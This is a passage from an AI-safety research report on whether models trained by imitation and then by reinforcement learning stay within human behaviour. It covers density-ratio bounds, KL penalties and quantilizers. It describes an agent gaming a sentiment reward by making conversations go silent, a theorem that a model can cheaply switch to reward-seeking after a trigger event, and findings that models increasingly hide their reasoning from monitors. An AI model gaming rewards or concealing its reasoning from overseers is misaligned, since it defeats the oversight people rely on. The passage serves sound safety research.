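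Nobody has ever been able to take total control, which weakens the historical part of the behaviour argument. The record reflects what people could do as well as what they wanted to do, and plenty of people have sought as much power as they could get. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. The behaviour argument is stronger against extinction than against domination, because someone who wanted to rule humanity would still usually want it to exist.

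Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments that imitation is dangerous. Most of these arguments involve a process inside the imitator, or a strange hypothesis about its data, taking over its behaviour. Two of the replies are directly relevant to whether an imitator would stay at human level.

One safety argument that rests on imitation is a reply to David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argued that a system trained to imitate human decisions should learn something like the planning that produces them. Optimal planning may be a simpler idea than human planning with all its limitations. A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore learn to plan optimally, and it could then choose to control humanity as the surest way to achieve its goal.

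Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced predictor should be able to tell these kinds of planning apart. People working very hard, such as engineers making ever smaller computer chips, behave nothing like a planner that would take over the world to be certain of success. Training compares explanations by how well they fit the data, so the optimal planner isn't favored for being similar to a better explanation. It also wouldn't be simple for the system to treat people as human planners in most situations and as perfect ones in a few.

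This reply fits the chess results reasonably well. The models that outperformed their teachers avoided some human blunders but were still far from playing like Stockfish. However, the reply covers only pure imitation, so it no longer applies if further training rewards the system for succeeding.

The other reply is to Gwern Branwen, who imagined an imitator that starts treating its own text as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as expected, and the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up on purpose. Even then, they argue, the system is imitating a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world. A novelist can write that an AI seized every government, but this wouldn't make it happen, even if the novelist's keyboard were connected to the internet.

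This second reply depends on a limit to human capability, since it works because the story's author couldn't produce a plan that succeeds. A system that filled in the details more competently than any author would still be writing what people write about, but its plan might not be harmless. The reply to Krueger doesn't depend on such a ceiling, because it concerns what kind of planning the data supports.

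Cohen and Hutter think long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible pose a very different risk from imitators, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system separately. Self-training makes that distinction less clear, because developers begin with an imitator and then change it.

### Asking for help when unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a bound on how far events could depart from what would have happened if a person had stayed in charge. The bound applies to an imitator that can ask its demonstrator, the person it imitates, to make a decision.

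The imitator keeps a collection of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It treats a model as plausible if the model is reasonably probable compared with the others, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

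Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

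The main theorem limits how probable any event can be under the imitator if that event would have been very unlikely had the demonstrator made every decision. This limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad, and the theorem holds even if the world never resets after a mistake.

But the limit falls extremely slowly. Suppose there are two possible actions, the imitator initially gives the correct model of the demonstrator a probability of 10%, and it considers a model if that model has at least 1% of the combined weight of itself and all models more probable than it. For a single decision, the formula gives a limit below 1 only if the demonstrator would have caused the event with a probability below about $10^{-346}$. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the imitator wrongly dismisses the correct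 model, and with these settings the chance of that is up to 10%. The simulated travel agency did far better than this, so the guarantee may be very pessimistic, but nobody could use it to certify a real system.

The proof also assumes that the collection contains the correct model of the demonstrator from the start. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computer model of a person is never exactly right. The demonstrator also has to remain available, although the imitator queries them less and less often. A language model that trains on its own answers normally has no demonstrator to query.

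### Limiting how much likelier anything becomes

A simpler bound applies to a model that has changed through selection or further training. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under a reference distribution that imitates people, and $q(y)$ its probability under the new model. The density ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ measures how many times likelier the output has become. Suppose this ratio is never more than $M$. For any set $B$ of bad outputs, we can add up the probabilities:

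$$q(B) = \sum_{y \in B} q(y) \leq M \sum_{y \in B} p(y) = M\,p(B)$$

If no output becomes more than $M$ times likelier, no bad event does either. Like the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, this guarantee doesn't require a list of bad events. It is also the best possible guarantee of its kind, because if some output became more than $M$ times likelier, that output might be the only bad one.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with this property, called a quantilizer, in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a range of actions, which might be weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top share. If it picks from the top 10%, each of those actions becomes 10 times as likely and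 the rest are never chosen, so $M$ is 10. For the top 1%, $M$ is 100.

Suppose the goal is to make money on the stock market, and one in a million of the trading plans that people might try would crash the market. A system that maximised profit might always choose such a plan. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would choose one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the plans that crash the market are the most profitable.

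Approximating the top of the human distribution is harder than defining it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading goals. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, where the best one imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, and they did somewhat worse than it on the other two.

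Carey also explains that the guarantee doesn't cover actions with zero probability under the demonstrations, because the demonstrations put no limit on how bad those actions might be. It depends just as much on the base distribution. A quantilizer built on the behaviour of reckless people would be reckless too, and if a harm is already common in that behaviour, a limit of $M$ times its probability can still allow it to happen every time.

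Choosing the best of $N$ samples gives a similar bound. An output can't be chosen unless it appears among the samples, and the chance that it appears is at most $N$ times its probability on a single draw. So $M$ is at most $N$. With the best of 1,000 samples, an output that has a one-in-a-billion chance on a single draw has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, no matter how bad the selection method is.

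The same limit applies to good events. A model with $M = 1{,}000$ can't answer a question correctly more than 1,000 times as often as the reference model does, so it can't reliably solve problems that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. On question B, a perfect verifier could raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 1 with $M = 10$. Better performance on harder problems requires a larger $M$, which weakens the safety guarantee by the same factor.

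The guarantee also weakens quickly when choices follow one another. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The reference model would cause it once in a billion times. Now suppose the system picks the best of 1,000 samples at each step, and the scoring method happens to rank the dangerous choice highest. Each step can multiply the probability by up to 1,000, so three steps can multiply it by up to a billion, which raises the upper bound on the probability of disaster to 1. The dangerous choice appears among the samples about 63% of the time at each step, so the probability of disaster is about 25%.

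Picking the best of 1,000 complete three-step plans would keep the factor at 1,000, so it matters whether the system selects whole plans or individual steps. For a language model writing one token at a time, a factor of 1.05 per token compounds to more than $10^{21}$ over 1,000 tokens. The factors can also multiply across rounds of self-training when each round selects from the outputs of the previous round's model.

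MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But if the choices are separate and the harm from each one adds up, the expected total harm stays within $M$ times the reference total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* relies on an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to long sequences of decisions. The assumption does not hold for the three-step disaster, because none of its steps does any harm alone.

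### Rare behaviour under two kinds of reward

Does self-training make a model less safe in this sense? The answer depends on where the reward comes from. When the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the ideal result raises the base probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them. Dividing by the base probability gives the density ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y')^{1+1/\beta}}$$

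The denominator is the same for every answer, so the ratio is largest for the most likely answer and smaller for rarer ones. It can't exceed 1 divided by the most likely answer's base probability, because no probability can be more than 1. If that answer starts at 0.6, as on question B, no answer can become more than 1.67 times as likely as it was, however long the sharpening continues.

With an outside reward $r$, the density ratio is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, so a rare answer gets the same boost as a common one with the same reward. *BSO* (2026), which treats safety training as density ratio matching, uses the same formula but subtracts a penalty for unsafe answers from the reward. An outside reward can therefore suppress dangerous behaviour or amplify it, depending on what the reward measures.

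We can see the difference if we add one more possible answer to question B, a harmful one with a probability of one in a million. The last column of the table assumes that an outside reward mistakenly gives 1 to this answer and 0 to all the others.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Harmful answer after sharpening | Harmful answer with a mistaken outside reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
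| 1 | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1/3 | $7.7 \times 10^{-24}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1/10 | $2.8 \times 10^{-64}$ | 0.02 |
| 1/20 | $4.6 \times 10^{-122}$ | 0.998 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal solution never makes an answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times more likely. That limit is about 20 when $\beta$ is 1/3 but about 485 million when $\beta$ is 1/20, so it rules out little when the penalty is light. Real training may also not reach the ideal solution. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that KL penalties can fail to keep a system's behaviour acceptable.

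Sharpening is safer than this only for behaviour that is rare in the situation at hand. If most people would lie in some situation, a sharpened model always lies there. A harmful act can also be very rare overall because the situation that provokes it is rare, yet still be what most people would do in that situation. Long answers are a further problem because even the most likely one has a tiny probability, so the limit of 1 divided by that probability can be enormous. In practice, the sharpening runs that collapsed into very short or repetitive text produced behaviour that was not at all typical of the base model.

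### Better answers from familiar behaviour

Transcendence, in which a model outscores everyone it imitates, affects the capability argument and the behaviour argument differently. In the earlier test of 100 questions, the best of the 1,000 people scored about 56 and the sharpened model scored 100. The model reached that score without a verifier or any information that people hadn't written down. The capability argument therefore fails for the best individual, and an overseer would find no single person able to match the model.

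But every answer the model gave was also the answer of 400 people. Sharpening raised the probability of each right answer from 0.4 to 1, so no answer to any question became more than 2.5 times as likely. If one person in a million would have written a threat instead of an answer, the sharpened model would be even less likely to write one, because pooling removes unusual motives along with unusual mistakes. The behaviour argument therefore still holds for this kind of superhuman performance, although the capability argument does not.

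The safety argument survives, but in a weaker form than Cohen and Hutter's. Their argument relies on a system that nobody can distinguish from a person, whereas a perfect score would immediately distinguish this model from one. If the crowd's answers to different questions were independent, a randomly assembled set of 100 answers would be all correct about once in $10^{40}$ times. The density-ratio bound for the whole test is therefore useless, even though the bound for each question is tight. The weaker argument is that the model does what people commonly do at each step, and seizing control of humanity is not a common choice at any step.

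That claim gives good protection against goals that hardly anyone has, but much less against things that people attempt and usually get wrong. In the earlier 500-step example, a person succeeded about once in 24,000 attempts and the pooled model succeeded 37% of the time, about 9,000 times as often. If a model is continuing the work of someone trying to plan a major fraud or make a dangerous pathogen, each step can be exactly what such a person would attempt, but pooling removes many of the mistakes that had been preventing the harm.

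## What remains of these arguments when training can leave human behaviour

The density-ratio bound applies only if people have some probability of taking every action the trained system might take. If the system might take even one action that people never would, the ratio for that action is infinite and no finite $M$ can bound it, even if the rest of the system's behaviour is ordinary.

Developers may not notice that training has taken a model outside human behaviour, because they normally compare the trained model with its base model. Suppose people never take some action, the base model gives it a probability of one in a million, and the trained model takes it half the time. The density ratio for that action is 500,000 relative to the base model but infinite relative to people.

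Part of the bound survives. Let $\delta$ be the trained system's total probability of doing anything whose density ratio relative to people is above $M$. Then for any set $B$ of bad outputs,

$$q(B) \leq M\,p(B) + \delta$$

This is still useful if $\delta$ is tiny. Whether it is tiny depends on how well developers can keep a system's behaviour close to human behaviour when they can only compare it with an imitation of people.

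### Close to the imitator but far from the people

The usual method is a penalty or limit on the KL divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the base model $\beta$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's density to the base model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. Because it is an average, a limit on it is looser than a limit on the ratio itself. A limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) allows an output with a base probability of one in 22,026 to become certain, or one with a base probability of one in a billion to occur about half the time. If no output could become more than 22,026 times likelier, the probability of the one-in-a-billion output would stay below one in 45,000.

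In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that a system can be very close to an imitator that is very close to a person, and still be infinitely far from the person. Their example amounts to a coin toss in which the person always produces tails. An imitator that has only seen tails can't rule out heads, so suppose it gives heads a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. A trained system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes produces heads and the person never does. If the trained system is allowed to diverge from the imitator by about 4.6 nats, it can produce heads every time.

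Pretraining lets a model give some probability to behaviour people never show, because it penalises the model only for giving a low probability to what people did. Putting 1% of the probability on such behaviour barely increases the loss.

### Reward-seeking in a new situation

An imitator has the least evidence in situations nobody has been in before. Cohen and colleagues study this case with an idealised learner called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability, and the learner then favours the programs that predict the data best. No real computer can run it, but it's a standard model of very careful, open-minded learning.

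Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any program that predicts people well, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens for the first time. After that, it searches for actions that earn a high reward.
2. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so past data can't favour either of them.
3. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator gives it about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability of the first.
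4. A trained system that follows the second program after $E$ is therefore no more than about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence from the imitator.

The theorem gives the extra length as

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The first two terms are the cost of describing the reward $U$ and recognising the event. The third is the cost of a number that the search needs, the target reward $v$ multiplied by the probability $\xi(h)$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself. An event such as the clock reaching a particular date takes very little code to describe.

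The limit doesn't depend on how decent the people are or how long the system runs after the event. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits, or about 693 nats. Left alone, the imitator would start seeking reward about once in $10^{301}$ times, so it is safe for all practical purposes. But if a system writes 10 million tokens over its lifetime, a penalty that allows one nat per 1,000 tokens allows 10,000 nats in total, far more than the 693 needed to switch to seeking reward.

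This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's case that pure imitation is probably safe. They argued that an imitator wouldn't naturally treat people as perfect planners in a few special situations, and here that hypothesis has only a tiny probability. The danger comes from reinforcement learning, which can find and amplify that behaviour.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but not that real training would find it. Calling the policy dangerous also assumes that getting nearly the maximum reward would be harmful. The result applies to one long lifetime. If each conversation instead starts afresh with its own budget of 10 nats, a 693-nat switch exceeds that budget, although simpler kinds of bad behaviour may not.

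Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even if the system's reference were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. A trained agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small language model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

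With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget at the start, but once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used very little. They also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit. With a budget of 10 nats, the agents didn't have enough to change the spacing and only partly established the silence.

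GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, and the table shows how often it chose the one from the model with the smaller budget. The base model counts as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

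Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human-written conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the imitator. This is an estimate, since nobody counted such conversations. People might also continue a silence once it had begun, so the most important question is how often they would begin one.

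In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch that average could therefore miss the change.

The experiment confirms that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking plans are themselves simple enough to be cheap, which the theorem also needs. (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), reaches a related conclusion by a different route: a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward occasionally contains enormous errors.)

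### Measuring distance from a more cautious imitator

The proposed remedy uses the imitator that asks for help, from the earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. Every density ratio measured against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio measured against the person, so a system that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the person. In the coin example, one plausible model gives heads zero probability, so the imitator does too, and no system with a finite KL budget can produce heads.

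Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

The system must also be able to stop and ask for help, because sometimes no action will fit within the budget. Asking becomes rarer over time, and the 2022 paper proves that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. The system could still ask often under this condition. A probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy it, yet the system would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability, though they expect a system built this way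 to be somewhat better than people.

In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that such a plan works only until people want AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if we can judge what deserves a reward in a new situation, we can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be. The first commenter thought judgements about results extend further than judgements about normal behaviour, since people would recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it involved steps no person would have taken.

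A third commenter suggested checking behaviour at several scales, since text that looks normal token by token may look strange when summarised. This seems sensible and would have caught the silent teacher, but it would be less effective against a plan that looks reasonable at every scale a reviewer thinks to check.

### Imitating the way people learn

If the safety argument fails because of reinforcement learning, developers could try to improve a system by imitation alone. Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal for adversarially robust augmentation and distillation depends on this approach. A person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI system, under a protocol meant to ensure that the advice can't harm the person by their own standards. Developers then train a model to imitate the assisted person.

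Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, objected that the imitation step would lose too much ability. He argued that imitation can capture what someone knows at one moment, but not how that person works out something new over weeks or months. Wyeth replied that dangerous AI would also need to cope with unfamiliar problems, and saw no reason why imitation should produce that ability much later than other methods, since people learn and a good enough imitation of a person should too.

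Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Suppose we train AlphaZero until its chess rating is 2500, about grandmaster level, and then train a transformer on records of the whole training run. Byrnes was confident that the transformer, with its weights fixed, couldn't continue the process and reach 3500.

Gwern Branwen replied that a language model could write out chess or Go positions and possible moves as text, search through them, and train on the improved evaluations. Byrnes largely agreed, but this scheme changes the model's weights by a method other than imitating people, so it didn't answer his question.

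Wyeth at first agreed that the transformer would fail. After learning that Byrnes meant to include future imitation methods, Wyeth said that such a method could succeed without AlphaZero's training procedure if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero had.

Byrnes's other objection was about safety. If developers add a separate method for continued learning to an imitator, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the result. He gave the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then trains to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind.

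Wyeth replied that the system would train only by imitation, with no second objective. It would use better algorithms to copy people faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. Wyeth thought that without the imitation step, the plan might not scale past a certain point but would still leave people better placed than before.

Byrnes and Wyeth therefore agree about what the safety argument covers, but disagree about whether pure imitation can ever reach the abilities developers want. Even if Wyeth is right, the comparison with people gets weaker as the system learns more. People's records might show what someone does after ten years of study, but no one has studied for a thousand. At that point $p(y)$ has to come from the imitator's own extrapolation, so the developer is again measuring distance from an imitator rather than a person.

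### What selects the new ideas

In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For them to build up new sciences as humanity did, there must be some way to select which ideas to keep. He expects mistakes to accumulate if the models keep whatever seems right to them. If ideas are instead selected by the results of acting on them, he expects the models to end up pursuing those results ruthlessly.

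In this report's terms, keeping whatever seems right is training with a self-reward, and keeping what works is training with a verifier. In experiments with self-reward, nearly all long runs eventually got worse, which supports Byrnes's first expectation. But using a verifier isn't enough to justify his second, because a proof checker also selects ideas by results and doesn't reward a model for gaining power. Whether the second expectation holds depends on what the verifier measures and what the model can do to change the verdict.

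Levoso, a commenter, objected that Byrnes was describing language models that imitate people badly, not a problem with imitation itself. People also learn from consequences, and their social instincts usually keep them from becoming ruthless. A better imitator might copy both the learning and the instincts. Another commenter thought continued training in good character would more likely than not keep such systems decent. Byrnes doubted that this would hold through unlimited further learning, because new training would eventually outweigh what the model had learned from people.

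Byrnes gave a more technical reason for doubting imitation in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026). He predicts that a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed couldn't extend the subject, even with linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to interpret the textbooks each time it writes a token, and a reader can't understand eigenvectors before understanding matrices. He argues that the model's own notes don't help because it has to interpret those afresh too, whereas a person would gradually change as they studied.

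A commenter replied that written notes do remove the limit on the number of steps. The model can work out one idea, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and build on that explanation later. Training could reward it for writing useful notes. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be a good one because a developer could filter the training text and test the resulting model on problems that no textbook covers.

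Part of Byrnes's evidence has become weaker since March 2026, when he wrote that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. In October, Dana Moshkovitz's first impression of the Unique Games proof was that the model had invented an entirely new code. The code is one idea rather than a new field, and the model had probably received a lot of training besides imitation.

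### How much of a model comes from imitation

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the language models of 2026 still get most of their abilities from imitation. He thinks RLVR matters a lot in practice but adds little compared with what the models learned from people. He estimates that even if RLVR used half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

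He draws on several of the sharpening studies, including those by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du, but warns against relying on them too much because they used older open models. His caution is justified because Karan and Du's result didn't hold on harder problems.

Byrnes also compares the contributions of imitation and RLVR using what he calls bits of selection. Suppose random text would complete a task once in $10^{100}$ attempts, a base model once in 1,000, and the model after RLVR nine times in 10. Imitation has then contributed about 322 bits and RLVR about 10.

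The second number matters more for safety. It is the base-2 logarithm of a density ratio, so a 900-fold increase in the chance of success is about 10 bits. But its value for one task isn't a maximum over everything the model might do, so it doesn't limit harmful behaviour. It can also be much larger for long tasks. Byrnes discusses a problem with 20 steps, where the base model gets each step right 10% of the time and the trained model 95%. He doesn't count this as a genuinely new solution, yet the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from $10^{-20}$ to about 36%, or 65 bits. So a model whose individual steps are all recognisably human can still produce overall results very far from what people would achieve.

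Readers objected that some bits matter more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, whereas reinforcement learning may change its goals and how it reasons. Byrnes agreed with much of this but noted that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something goal-like from people.

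Another reader asked why companies would spend perhaps a fifth of their compute on a method that teaches so little. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that companies badly want, and that the only way to get it with less compute is to imitate a model that already has it. The earlier experiment with borrowed tokens also showed that a small change can have a large effect.

Byrnes cares where a model's abilities come from because he expects imitation to produce human kinds of misbehaviour and reinforcement learning to produce ruthless pursuit of a score. He expects further RLVR to dilute whatever decency a model learned from people. He argues that if the small amount used so far already causes problems, that is a bad sign for models trained with more. The argument would be stronger if someone had measured how quickly this dilution happens, but Byrnes says he doesn't know how to calculate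 a limit on it.

### Whether visible reasoning stays informative

Byrnes also cites the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, as evidence that RLVR hasn't completely transformed models. Models learn to write this text in a human way through imitation, and training that rewards only the final answer doesn't reward keeping it that way. Byrnes would therefore expect a complete transformation to have made the text unreadable, but it is still mostly readable, though odd in places. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has made the argument in reverse, saying that because most of a model's ability comes from imitation, its reasoning should stay readable unless training methods change.

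A readable chain of thought can still leave out important parts of the model's reasoning. A commenter compared it to a mathematician's notes, which use familiar words even when the idea came from an intuition the mathematician couldn't describe. For the legibility argument, overseers need to know whether the text shows how the model reached its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied whether oversight of this kind will last. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed published research. They looked at how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, argues that these checks matter more as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

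In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported clearer evidence that monitoring is becoming more difficult. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely follows improvements in pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, but a better-pretrained model also has less need to write out its reasoning. Limiting reinforcement learning might therefore keep the written reasoning readable without keeping it informative.

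### What a developer would need to measure

A developer could still defend a weaker capability argument, that a system can't do certain dangerous things better than a named group of people could in a stated time. Testing this requires measuring success on whole tasks, because small improvements at each step can add up to a very large one overall. The tests should include the tools, repeated attempts and combinations of systems that a user could afford. The developer would need to repeat the tests after each stage of training, and could use the expected number of successful groups to judge in advance whether the next stage is likely to teach a dangerous skill.

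For the behaviour argument, the developer would need estimates of $M$ and $\delta$ relative to people. Scoring human text with the model shows only how well the model predicts people, which is the direction that pretraining already measures. One way to estimate the other direction is to train a classifier on equal numbers of human and system episodes. If $c$ is the probability it gives that the system produced episode $y$, an ideal classifier satisfies

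$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

A perfect score on a hard test would get a high ratio too, so the classifier should look at the kinds of action a system takes, such as deceiving someone or acquiring access it doesn't need, rather than how well it performs. Reviewers could then examine the episodes with the highest ratios. If they check 10,000 randomly chosen episodes and find no action that people would never take, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, which would still allow about 300 such episodes in a million. The sample also has to include unfamiliar situations, since a rate measured in ordinary use doesn't apply to events that have never happened.

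The legibility argument could still be made as the claim that a system can't carry out certain harmful tasks without writing down reasoning that reveals what it is doing. To support this claim, the developer would find the hardest of these tasks that the model can complete without visible reasoning, and measure how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches attempts that a monitor of actions alone would miss. The model should try to hide its intentions during these tests, because a monitor that works only on cooperative models gives little protection against an uncooperative one.
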